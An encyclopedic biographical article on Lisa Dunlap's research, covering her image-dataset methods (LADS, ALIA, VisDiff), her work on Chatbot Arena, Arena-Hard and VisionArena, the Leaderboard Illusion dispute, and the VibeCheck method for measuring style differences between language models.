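# Lisa Dunlap: from computer vision to the evaluation of language models

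## Berkeley, systems research and computer vision, to 2023

Lisa Dunlap is a computer scientist who works on evaluating AI models, particularly on methods that describe in plain language how two models or datasets differ. She studied at the University of California, Berkeley, as an undergraduate and stayed for her doctorate, submitting her dissertation in spring 2026. She was a core contributor to Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous chatbots and vote.

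People choosing between two AI models usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that yields a score. The score may show that accuracy fell from 75% to 72% between versions, but it doesn't show developers which inputs now cause problems or what the new version does differently. In her dissertation, *So What's the Vibe?* (2026), Dunlap argues that the explanation is in the data around a model: its outputs, the requests people bring to it, and the examples it learned from. No one could read all of this data, so much of her work since late 2023 develops methods for using other models to analyze it and for checking their findings.

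### Systems research

Dunlap credits two undergraduate mentors, Richard Liaw and Alvin Wan, with getting her into research. Her early work was largely in machine-learning systems, the software that lets people train models on many machines at once. The speaker biography for *Evaluation beyond benchmarks* (2026), her talk at the University of Washington, lists her as a core contributor to Ray Tune, a tool for tuning hyperparameters. These are settings that a developer fixes before training starts, such as the size of the corrections a model makes as it learns. Good values are hard to guess, so developers train many copies of a model with different settings and compare them. Ray Tune spreads those runs over a cluster of computers. The publication list *Lisa Dunlap* includes three papers on the same problem: HyperSched (2019), about shifting computing power between runs when a deadline is near,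 and two from 2021, RubberBand and *Elastic Hyperparameter Tuning on the Cloud*.

Her work with Wan was closer to her later interests. An ordinary image classifier turns its internal measurements of a picture into an answer in one opaque final step. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) replaced that step with a decision tree, a series of smaller decisions that a person can follow from the top down. Earlier combinations of neural networks and decision trees had given up either accuracy or readability. NBDT matched or beat modern networks on the standard image collections CIFAR and ImageNet, and did up to 16% better on classes it had not seen in training. Wan was first author and Dunlap second of eight.

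Berkeley admitted her to the PhD as a systems student who wanted to work on AI. Joseph Gonzalez, the last author on the decision-tree paper, had guided her since her undergraduate years and later chaired her dissertation committee. He also connected her to the Sky Computing Lab, where systems research continued. She says Trevor Darrell, of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab, took a chance on a systems admit, and she moved into computer vision with him. A few years into the degree, she joined Jacob Steinhardt's group, which had been working on automatically describing how two collections of text differ. She and her co-authors would later apply that idea to images.

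### Models that meet unfamiliar images

Her first vision papers as a doctoral student deal with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A system that learned road signs from photographs taken in sunshine may fail in snow. Photographing signs in snow, in fog and at night would help, but it quickly becomes expensive. A cheaper remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered or generated examples to the training set so that the model can handle more variety. Traditionally, the alterations were mechanical, such as flipping the picture, cropping it or shifting its colours.

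CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, offered another approach. It converts images and phrases into embeddings, lists of numbers that act as positions in a shared space, so that a photograph of a puffin is near the words "a photo of a puffin". To classify an image, CLIP needs only the names of the classes, and it picks the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's. It works well on unfamiliar styles, but on a specialised task it often does far worse than a model trained for that task. Training CLIP further on the task fixes this but tends to worsen its performance elsewhere.

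In *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (2022), Dunlap, Clara Mohri and colleagues tried to keep both advantages by describing the shift in words. Dunlap and Mohri contributed equally, with Dunlap's name first. Their method, LADS, uses no pictures from the new conditions. Instead, the user types one description of the training images, such as "a photo of a puffin", and another of the images to come, such as "a painting of a puffin". The difference between the two text embeddings gives a direction in CLIP's space, and a small network learns to move the embeddings of the training photographs in that direction.

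The researchers trained the network with two penalties. The first is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the network's shift of an embedding and the direction given by the text, so it is zero when the two align. Used alone, this penalty removed some of the information that identifies a puffin, so the researchers added a second, which grows when CLIP can no longer recognise the right class in the shifted embedding. In most runs they gave the two penalties equal weight. They then trained a simple classifier on the original and shifted embeddings together.

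On two benchmarks that move between photographs, sketches and paintings, the method raised accuracy in the new domains by 1–3% over the usual ways of adapting CLIP, with no loss in the old one. The large gains came on two datasets that researchers had deliberately biased, where accuracy in the new domains nearly doubled relative to fine-tuned models. In one of these, Waterbirds, the training images show every landbird pasted onto a forest and every waterbird onto water, but the test images mix the backgrounds, so a model that has only learned to recognise water does badly. The method helps only with a shift that someone has foreseen and can describe in words.

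The next paper took over the job of finding the words. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, presented ALIA, with Dunlap as first author and Alyssa Umino second. It has a stage for describing, one for editing and one for throwing things away:

1. A captioning model writes a caption for every training image. GPT-4 reads 200 of the captions and condenses them into fewer than ten settings that leave out the class, such as an animal "near a large body of water in the middle of a field".
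2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, edits the original photographs to match those settings. Because it starts from a real photograph, the animal should survive the change of scenery.
3. CLIP removes edits that no longer show the right sort of thing at all. A classifier with training on the original photographs then removes subtler failures.

The last filter discards the edited images about which the classifier is most confident. For each class, the researchers computed the classifier's average confidence in the correct label on the original data. If the classifier is at least that confident about an edited image and labels it correctly, the edit has probably changed too little to be worth adding. If it is that confident and labels the image incorrectly, the edit has probably turned one animal into another.

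The best result came from a subset of iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The classifier had to sort the photographs into seven classes and was tested on two locations absent from the training data. A standard classifier reached 67.51%, and 84.87% with ALIA's images. None of the alternatives, which included adding some 2,200 real photographs from new locations, got above 77.56%. As Dunlap and colleagues point out, ALIA had a slight advantage over the real photographs because they had taken its descriptions of settings from empty background shots of the test locations.

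Other results were more mixed. Accuracy on iWildCam was 79.92% with hand-written prompts and 82.57% with GPT-4's descriptions, and the filters accounted for the rest of the gain. Results varied by two to four points over three runs, so they suggest that each step helps but don't establish by how much. On a set of 200 bird species, RandAugment, a conventional method that alters images at random, scored slightly higher than ALIA, at 72.89% to about 72%. ALIA's benefit on that set also ran out once the number of generated images exceeded a fifth of the original training set.

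According to a note on their public code page, Dunlap and colleagues corrected the bird result after an outside reader found a bug in how their program saved its models. When they reran the experiments, conventional augmentation beat ALIA on the birds. They also replaced an aircraft dataset with Waterbirds, citing various problems with the aircraft data. The figures above come from the revised paper of October 2023. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) soon introduced a competing method. It criticised ALIA as "open-loop" because ALIA does not use the classifier's performance to improve its prompts, and reported better results with fewer images from a method that does.

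### Why she changed direction

In the "Lessons Learned" at the end of her dissertation, Dunlap writes that she began the PhD thinking most machine-learning problems are data problems, and that understanding data better would speed up the building of models. She instead spent her first few years on this line of research, usually called domain adaptation, because nobody had yet defined the problems that interested her, and "I had convinced myself that meant they weren't real research." Gonzalez roughly divided research into explaining why everyone is wrong, doing much better what people already do, and finding new problem statements. Dunlap thinks she would have settled sooner if she had known this at the start.

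This account is retrospective and perhaps a bit hard on the early papers. ALIA already used one model to caption pictures and another to summarize the captions, which is a good part of the next paper's method. The purpose of the description changed between the two papers. ALIA used it to make more training images, and people had no particular need to read it.

### VisDiff

In December 2023, *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made the description itself the goal. Dunlap and Yuhui Zhang of Stanford were equal first authors, and a coin flip decided the order. Her three Berkeley advisers and Serena Yeung-Levy of Stanford jointly supervised the work. The paper received an oral presentation at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2024.

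They named the task set difference captioning. The aim is to produce a phrase that is true of the images in one set, A, more often than of those in another, B. Many phrases usually qualify, and a user wants the one that best separates the sets. If A has more pictures of people around dining tables, "birthday party" may be correct, but "people posing for a picture" covers more of the difference.

No model at the time could reason about thousands of images at once, so VisDiff splits the work between a proposer, which generates possible differences from a small sample, and a ranker, which tests each one on all the images. Two earlier systems for text, D3 and D5, worked the same way. Ruiqi Zhong, the first author of D3, also co-authored VisDiff.

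Suppose both sets show horses, but the pictures in A all come from races. VisDiff draws 20 images at random from each set, and a captioning model, BLIP-2, describes each one ("a group of jockeys and horses are racing on a green field"). VisDiff then gives both lists of captions to GPT-4 and asks for ten concepts that are more likely to be true of A than of B. GPT-4 might return "multiple jockeys" or "horse racing events". VisDiff does this three times, with fresh samples each time, and pools the suggestions. Some of them will reflect only which pictures happened to be drawn.

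The ranker filters those out. CLIP measures how well each phrase fits every image in both sets, as the cosine similarity between the phrase's embedding and the image's. VisDiff then computes the phrase's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random image from A fits the phrase better than a random image from B. A phrase that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and one that separates the sets perfectly scores 1. The suggestions in the paper's horse-racing illustration scored between 0.70 and 0.91. A statistical test (a t-test at the 0.05 level) removes phrases whose fit does not differ reliably between the sets.

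CLIP needs to process each image only once, however many phrases there are to test. The alternative, asking a model a yes-or-no question about each pairing of phrase and image, takes far more computation. It also gave worse rankings, which the researchers attributed mainly to the coarseness of yes-or-no answers.

To test VisDiff's accuracy, they built a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. Thirty-seven pairs came from existing collections of ImageNet variants and differed mostly in style. For the other 150, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers fetched 100 images from the web for each sentence. GPT-4 also marked VisDiff's answers, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a miss. Its marks had a correlation of 0.80 with the average marks of four human annotators. In the table, "top-1" is the average mark of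 the highest-ranked phrase, and "top-5" is the average of the best mark among the first five phrases.

| Difficulty | Example of a pair | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Dogs or cats playing in a park | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | SUVs or sedans on the road | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | People practising yoga or meditating in the mountains | 61% | 80% |

The ranker clearly helped on the hard pairs. Without it, in GPT-4's original order, the figures were 54% and 68%. The case for captions is weaker than the paper suggests. Showing GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, all 40 pictures in one grid worked better on the easy pairs (95% top-1) and only four points worse on the hard ones (57%), a difference of two pairs out of 50. The researchers also preferred captions because they were cheaper.

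Real collections are rarely as clean as these, so the team also swapped images between the two sets in the hard pairs. With 30% of the images in the wrong set, top-1 accuracy was still 49%, compared with 63% for the unmixed sets in the same experiment.

These numbers, and some of the failures, reflect the models used in 2023. Short captions lose detail. BLIP-2 described cupcakes with buttercream and cupcakes with fondant in much the same words, so GPT-4 could not find the difference. CLIP is poor at judging position, so a phrase like "a plant to the left of the couch" tends to rank too low. A few extreme scores can also push an overly narrow phrase to the top, as when "seagulls in flight" ranked above "birds in flight" as a description of pictures of birds. The benchmark contains almost no differences in position, size or image quality, so it gives little idea of how VisDiff handles them.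 *ImageSet2Text* (2025) partly fixed the captioning problem by giving the proposer a structured description of each whole set instead of separate captions, and got better answers in five of six comparisons.

Dunlap and colleagues call VisDiff an assistive tool and advise against using it without a person to interpret the results. Their main application, comparing ImageNet with ImageNetV2, shows why. Other researchers built ImageNetV2 in 2019, a test set meant to reproduce ImageNet as closely as possible, yet models trained on ImageNet lost 11–14% in accuracy on it, for unclear reasons. VisDiff's top description of the newer set was "photos taken from Instagram". This fits the dates, since the new pictures were put online between 2012 and 2014, when Instagram was growing fast, and the old ones were earlier. For the class "horizontal bar", the new set included gymnastics from the 2012 Olympics.

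So the difference looks real, but the researchers present it only as a conjectured cause of the drop in accuracy. The closest test was a separate run in which VisDiff compared the pictures that two standard classifiers got wrong with those they got right. The results suggested that the classifiers did worse on pictures with people in them. The researchers checked this by using an object detector to find such pictures, and accuracy was about 3 points lower when people were present. On those figures, people posing at dining tables could explain only a small part of a drop of 11% or more.

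They also used VisDiff to compare images that two generative models, versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, made from the same prompts. Its descriptions of version 2's images included vivid, contrasting colours and, unexpectedly, frames and borders. Measurements supported both findings. Average colour saturation was higher in version 2, though only by a few percent, and an edge detector found long, straight white lines in 13.6% of its images, against 5.4% for version 1.

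## Chatbot Arena and the data from its users, 2024 to 2025

VisDiff could describe how two models' outputs differed, but it couldn't show which outputs people preferred. Dunlap's next projects used data on those preferences from Chatbot Arena, which opened in spring 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes there by January 2024.

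### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types any request and gets answers from two models, which the site picks and labels only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Each vote produces a preference label, a record of which answer the person preferred, or that the two tied.

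The Arena ranks models using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength and predicts results from the difference between strengths. This accounts for the quality of a model's opponents, whereas counting wins would reward a model for facing weak ones. Suppose model A wins three out of four votes against B (odds of 3 to 1), and B wins two out of three against C (2 to 1). The method then predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A against C, a win rate of about 86%, even if no one has compared the two directly. Real votes are never this consistent, so the Arena calculates the strengths that best fit all of them. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly stronger, meaning that their whole margin of error lies above its own. Models with similar strengths can therefore share a rank.

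The published scores imitate Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *The Multimodal Arena is Here!*, print the formula with the constant e where Elo has 10, which would make it 56%. This looks like a slip.)

LMArena's page for the project lists Dunlap as a contributor to Chatbot Arena and Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos as leads. The project's advisers include Gonzalez and Darrell, who also advised her PhD. Dunlap did not start the site, and her name is not on the launch post by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) or on the 2024 paper. Her published work on the Arena mostly turns data from its users into benchmarks and datasets.

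### Arena-Hard

A new model needs days or weeks of voting before its place on the leaderboard settles, which is too slow for a developer who wants to compare today's version with yesterday's. Arena-Hard replaces the live requests with 500 fixed ones and the voters with an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Tianle Li and Chiang led the project, and Dunlap was fourth author. The team announced it in April 2024 in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, published by LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the Arena at the time.

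The selection process, later named BenchBuilder, started from 200,000 requests by Arena users:

1. Software converts each request into an embedding and groups similar ones into clusters. This produced more than 4,000 topics.
2. A language model gives each request a point for every quality it has out of seven: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
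3. The pipeline averages the points in each cluster and drops any cluster with an average below 6. That left 250.
4. It draws two requests at random from each remaining cluster, which makes 500.

Clusters about game development and mathematical proofs scored well, and a vague one about design styles scored badly. To test the scores, the researchers took 50 requests at each score and compared GPT-4 with a weaker model, Llama-70b. GPT-4 won more often as the score rose, so the high-scoring requests separated strong models from weak ones. Using these requests also makes the benchmark mostly a test of technical problem-solving, which is only part of what people use chatbots for.

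The judge scores a model by comparing the model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4. For each request, the judge first writes its own answer, then chooses one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers run every comparison twice with the order swapped. They then apply the same Bradley-Terry calculation to the 1,000 verdicts as is used for the Arena's votes. A full run cost about $25.

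The team proposed two measures of a benchmark's quality. Separability is the share of model pairs that the benchmark separates, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Agreement compares the benchmark with the Arena's English-language votes, and counts only pairs that the votes separate. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates the two models in the same order as the votes, −1 if it separates them in the reverse order, and 0 if it doesn't separate them. The agreement score is the average, which can be lower than the percentage of pairs in the right order. A score of 89% could mean 89 right and 11 undecided out of 100, or 94 right, 5 reversed and 1 undecided.

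The comparison covered 20 leading models. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are other benchmarks that use LLM judges. Rank correlation is the usual measure of how closely two rankings match.

| Benchmark | Agreement with Arena votes | Separability | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 26.1% | 22.6% | 91.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 81.2% | 83.2% | 90.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 89.1% | 87.4% | 94.1% |

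MT-Bench put the models in roughly the right order, but their scores were so close together that a developer could rarely trust the difference between two of them. Arena-Hard's lead over AlpacaEval is far smaller than its lead over MT-Bench, so the headline comparison with MT-Bench overstates the advance. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, which depends on the style correction described below.

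The result also depends heavily on the judge. The 89.1% agreement was with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. When the researchers used Claude 3 Opus instead, agreement fell to 66.7%, and the three Claude models gained between 11 and 17 points. Both judges favored detailed answers. When the team told GPT-3.5 to explain things as thoroughly as possible, its win rate rose from 23% to 30% with GPT-4 Turbo judging and from 28% to 41% with Claude. More detailed answers may be more helpful, as LMSYS noted. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges in general put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

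A second version of Arena-Hard followed in spring 2025. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, it has 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The original is now mainly useful as a record. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists its results for 72 models, with OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 at the top.

### Style control

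People are susceptible to presentation too. In August 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place on the leaderboard with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was much better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang suspected that long, neatly formatted answers were winning votes regardless of content. They introduced a correction called style control in *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024). Dunlap was not an author, but she and her colleagues soon used style control.

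The correction adds a term to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (style weights × style differences)

The style differences cover length and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The calculation divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, because 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter much more next to a 20-token answer than next to a 500-token one. It then estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together from all the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length weight accounts for that advantage, so it isn't counted in the models' strengths.

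Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, while each kind of formatting had a weight of 0.031 or less. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Voters may still have been right about the long answers. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and more likely to be correct, so correcting for length can take away credit the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and said randomised trials would be needed to settle it. The Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features, and by October 2026 the style-controlled ranking was the default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

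### VisionArena

Dunlap helped lead the work of bringing images to the site. She and Christopher Chou of Stanford shared first authorship of the June 2024 launch post, which reported 17,429 votes in two weeks. They also shared first authorship of *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), which released 230,000 conversations between users and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text.

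The conversations date from February to September 2024. The site was free and needed no registration, but users had to accept terms that let the team publish what they wrote. In side-by-side mode, users whose first message included an image got two VLMs and everyone else got two text models, so people who had come for an ordinary chatbot could easily try sending an image. Before releasing the data, the team ran automated tools to remove faces and personal details.

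Only 30,000 of the conversations have preference labels, and these are anonymous battles among 17 models. The other 200,000 are chats with 45 models, from about 73,000 users in 138 languages. Roughly 15% of these chats involve a stock picture from a "random image" button.

People asked the models to solve maths and coding problems, identify paintings and places, read tables and diagrams, explain jokes and write stories. Most questions required reading text inside the image, which surprised the researchers. Homework and diagrams were more common in the direct chats, while captions, humour and creative writing were more common in the battles. Chou and colleagues guess that people used the direct chats to get free help from commercial models with their daily work. If so, the votes behind the ranking come from a more playful mix of questions than people ask when they need help.

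To check how far the votes could be trusted, four PhD students, acting as experts, labelled 516 battles. Scores based on their choices had a correlation of 0.88 with scores based on users' votes. On 100 battles that three of them labelled, users agreed with the experts 72% of the time, leaving out ties, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (77%). Neither rate is very high, and Dunlap's dissertation later calls such signals noisy.

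The models struggled more with homework and coding than with captions. Users pressed the "both are bad" button in 31% of homework battles and 29% of coding battles, against 11% for captions. The researchers also collected ten images that most or all of the leading models got wrong. One is a transit map with many crossing lines. When asked which line joined two stations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each named a different line. Another is a joke about the "square root" of a cat, in which the markings on a cat's back look like a smaller cat. All three models explained the joke confidently but missed the smaller cat. Models of this generation commonly had trouble with spatial reasoning, counting and distorted images.

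Style control changed the ranking most for captions, humour and Vietnamese conversations. The weight on length was 0.46 for captions and 0.19 for homework. Chou and colleagues suspect that most models could already describe a picture adequately, so voters chose based on presentation. InternVL2, the highest-rated open model, ranked 9th overall and 7th for captions, but lost places once the researchers corrected for style. Its answers were unusually long for a model of its class. The researchers raise the possibility of "preference hacking", where a developer trains a model to produce the long or well-formatted answers that win votes.

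The team also used the data to fine-tune Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. They trained one copy on 100,000 VisionArena conversations with the strongest models and another on 100,000 examples from an older training set, LLaVA-Instruct. On MMMU, a benchmark with fixed correct answers, the VisionArena copy scored 43.0% and the other 27.9%, a difference of 15 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 17. On WildVision-Bench, which uses an LLM judge as a proxy for human preference, the scores were 56.9% and 10.4%. Meta's own fine-tuned version, trained on more than 3 million examples, did better than the VisionArena copy on MMMU, with 50.7%, but worse on WildVision-Bench, with 47.2%. It is unclear from the experiment how much of the gain over LLaVA-Instruct came from using real users' questions, because the VisionArena answers came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were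 probably better too.

The paper included a low-cost substitute for the live vision ranking, VisionArena-Bench, which applies the Arena-Hard approach to 500 requests with images. Its ranking of 16 models correlated 97.3% with the live one, compared with 80.2% for WildVision-Bench. The live ranking had grown to 694,202 votes on 102 models by 13 March 2026, according to Arena (2026), as the site is now called. Arena-Hard and VisionArena became chapters 4 and 5 of Dunlap's dissertation. Other groups have applied anonymous voting to new fields, most recently data science, in *DSArena* (2026).

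### The Leaderboard Illusion

By 2025 a lot of money depended on the main leaderboard. The project was becoming a company, LMArena, which announced $100 million in seed funding. In April of that year, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the platform's policies for testing, sampling and retiring models favoured a few large developers. The criticism was not directed at Dunlap, who did not lead the project.

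Their central finding was that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Every score includes some luck, so the highest of several scores will on average be too high, even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

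They also found that the Arena showed large companies' models to users more often, which gave those companies more data to train on. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on the Arena-Hard test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

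Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research lab. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that users were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than its commercial rivals.

Arena replied on 9 May 2025 that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. The two scores for the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, and the training result came from a fixed test with an LLM judge instead of human voters. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena also planned to label the model's score provisional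 until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' largest figure, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, comes from a simulation in which they chose the spread of scores, and elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for twenty versions. But overlapping margins of error don't refute the main complaint, because a developer who publishes only the best score is taking advantage of such random differences.

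New votes would correct for luck but wouldn't remove the advantage of a version that a developer had picked or tuned to appeal to Arena voters. Arena regards this practice as a proper use of the benchmark, which is meant to help developers find their best model, while Singh and colleagues call it overfitting. The Arena team had objected to one such case a few weeks earlier. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it added the publicly released version to the site.

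## VibeCheck: measuring differences in style between language models

In the conclusion of the dissertation, Dunlap gives the example of users choosing model A over model B 62% of the time. The votes alone don't explain what A is doing differently, which Dunlap writes is usually something specific, such as being funnier or more willing to take a stance. Style control can show how much length and formatting contribute, but only because someone thought to count them. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) aims to find such differences automatically and measure how closely each one tracks people's votes.

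Krishna Mandal was second author, and the other three authors were Dunlap's Berkeley advisers. In 2025, Dunlap and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the acknowledgements, Dunlap thanks her advisers for embracing a paper that uses the word "vibe" more than 290 times.

### What counts as a vibe

People who use several chatbots for long enough can often tell which one wrote an answer. Dunlap and colleagues call the traits that identify a model its vibes. They define a vibe as an axis along which two texts can perceptibly differ. Each end of the axis has a description, as in "Tone: low = formal, high = friendly", and neither end has to be better.

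A judge reads a prompt and the two models' answers, then scores the pair on the vibe. The score is 1 if A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are about equal or the axis doesn't apply, as with coding style when neither answer contains code.

VibeCheck uses two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B. Each judge compares every pair of answers twice, the second time with the order swapped, and its score for the pair is 0 if its choice depends on the order. VibeCheck then averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so scores of 1 and 0 give 1, and scores of 1 and −1 give 0.

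A useful vibe should meet three criteria:

- Judges agree about it. The measure is Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. VibeCheck drops any vibe below 0.2.
- It separates the models. The separability score is the average of the scores over all prompts, so it runs from −1 to 1. VibeCheck drops vibes that score within 0.05 of zero.
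- It predicts what users prefer. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from several factors at once, uses the vibe scores to predict which answer the user chose. A positive coefficient means that users tended to choose the answer that was higher on that axis, taking the other axes into account.

Only agreement and separability are used as filters. Dunlap and colleagues assume that the vibes matter to users because their instructions ask for informative differences, and they measure the link with preference afterwards. The cut-offs are also lenient. Dunlap and colleagues describe a kappa below 0.2 as weak agreement, and a model could reach a separability of 0.05 by being friendlier in 30% of pairs and less friendly in 25%.

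The scores in this example are invented. They rate two models on the axis from formal to friendly:

| Prompt | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Combined score | User chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | B |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 0 | A |

The judges agree on four prompts out of six. Given how often each judge uses each score, they would agree on a third of the prompts by chance, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.5. The combined scores add up to 2, which gives a separability of 2/6, or 0.33. Friendliness passes both filters, and A is the friendlier model. The user chose the friendlier answer in three of the four pairs that had one, so the regression coefficient would be positive. Six votes are far too few to rely on, and the real experiments used hundreds.

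### How VibeCheck finds vibes

The search adapts VisDiff's proposer and ranker to text. VisDiff compared two whole sets of images, whereas VibeCheck compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, so a difference in what people asked can't pass for a difference between the models. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o reads about 20 prompts with both models' answers, usually five at a time, and lists axes on which the answers differ. Many of these overlap, so VibeCheck groups similar ones and GPT-4o shortens the list to about ten. The instructions rule out axes like "content quality", because it is unclear what a high score would mean.
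2. The judges score a larger set of answers on every axis, and VibeCheck applies the two filters. It then fits one regression that guesses which model wrote which answer and another that guesses which answer the user preferred.
3. VibeCheck collects the pairs for which the first regression named the wrong model. GPT-4o looks through them for differences that the current list doesn't cover, and the new axes go through the same scoring and filters.

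Most of the experiments ran for three rounds. Dunlap and colleagues found that after three to five rounds, new vibes did little to help identify models. They evaluated the ten most useful vibes on held-out data.

### Llama 3 and other early tests

All the models in the experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their particular styles are now mainly of historical interest, but the results are still the best guide to how well the method works.

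The first test compared VibeCheck's findings with those of an earlier study, in which 200 annotators read answers to the same questions by humans and by GPT-3.5. That study found ten differences. VibeCheck's top ten vibes covered eight of them, including that GPT-3.5 was more formal, showed less emotion and cited fewer sources. Some of the matches are loose. For example, the researchers paired "cautious to give advice" with the human finding that GPT showed less bias and harmful information. Three of the ten vibes were also versions of "longer and more detailed". VibeCheck missed that GPT may make up facts and that it sticks to the literal question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was bad at detecting weaknesses it shared.

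Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and its 70B version soon ranked close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on the Arena, although those models often did better on conventional benchmarks. Dunlap co-wrote a blog post about this in May, and it was also the subject of VibeCheck's main experiment. She and her colleagues took battles between Llama and the other two models, using 839 to find vibes and another 839 to test them. They also ran VibeCheck separately on STEM prompts, including coding, and on writing prompts, which included humanities questions and general chat. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote a list of ten common differences, such as assertiveness and conciseness, without seeing the data.

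| Vibes used | Identifies model: all | STEM | Writing | Predicts vote: all | STEM | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 68.7% | 65.2% | 74.1% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 60.6% |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.3% | 68.7% | 77.2% | 59.3% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Predefined list | 72.1% | 65.9% | 75.0% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 59.5% |

VibeCheck was clearly better than the predefined list at telling the models apart, at least over all prompts, but it was no better at predicting votes. The paper's abstract gives VibeCheck's accuracy on preferences as 61%, but in the table that is the predefined list's figure. VibeCheck's advantage on writing prompts is about seven battles out of 277. The extra rounds probably didn't help with votes because they concentrate on pairs where VibeCheck got the model wrong, and a trait can identify a model without affecting how people vote.

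VibeCheck reports that Llama was funnier and more conversational than GPT-4 and Claude, gave more examples, and used more bold and italics. It used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often. It was more willing to discuss sensitive topics and commented less on ethics and its own limitations. Arena users tended to prefer humour, formatting that highlighted key points, and fewer comments on ethics. Dunlap and colleagues think these preferences may explain part of Llama's high ranking.

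Preferences depended on the task. Among the traits on the predefined list, humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning on writing prompts and losing on STEM prompts. Logical rigour had the strongest link with winning on STEM prompts and hardly mattered for writing. This fits Llama's record of winning 57% of the writing battles but only 44% of the STEM ones.

Dunlap and colleagues then tried three tasks for which they had no human votes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the better answers instead.

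| Task | Models | Favourite's win rate | Identifies model | Predicts preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | Command X and TNLG v2 | Command X, 71% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Solving maths problems | GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B | GPT-4o, 76% | 97.1% | 72.8% |
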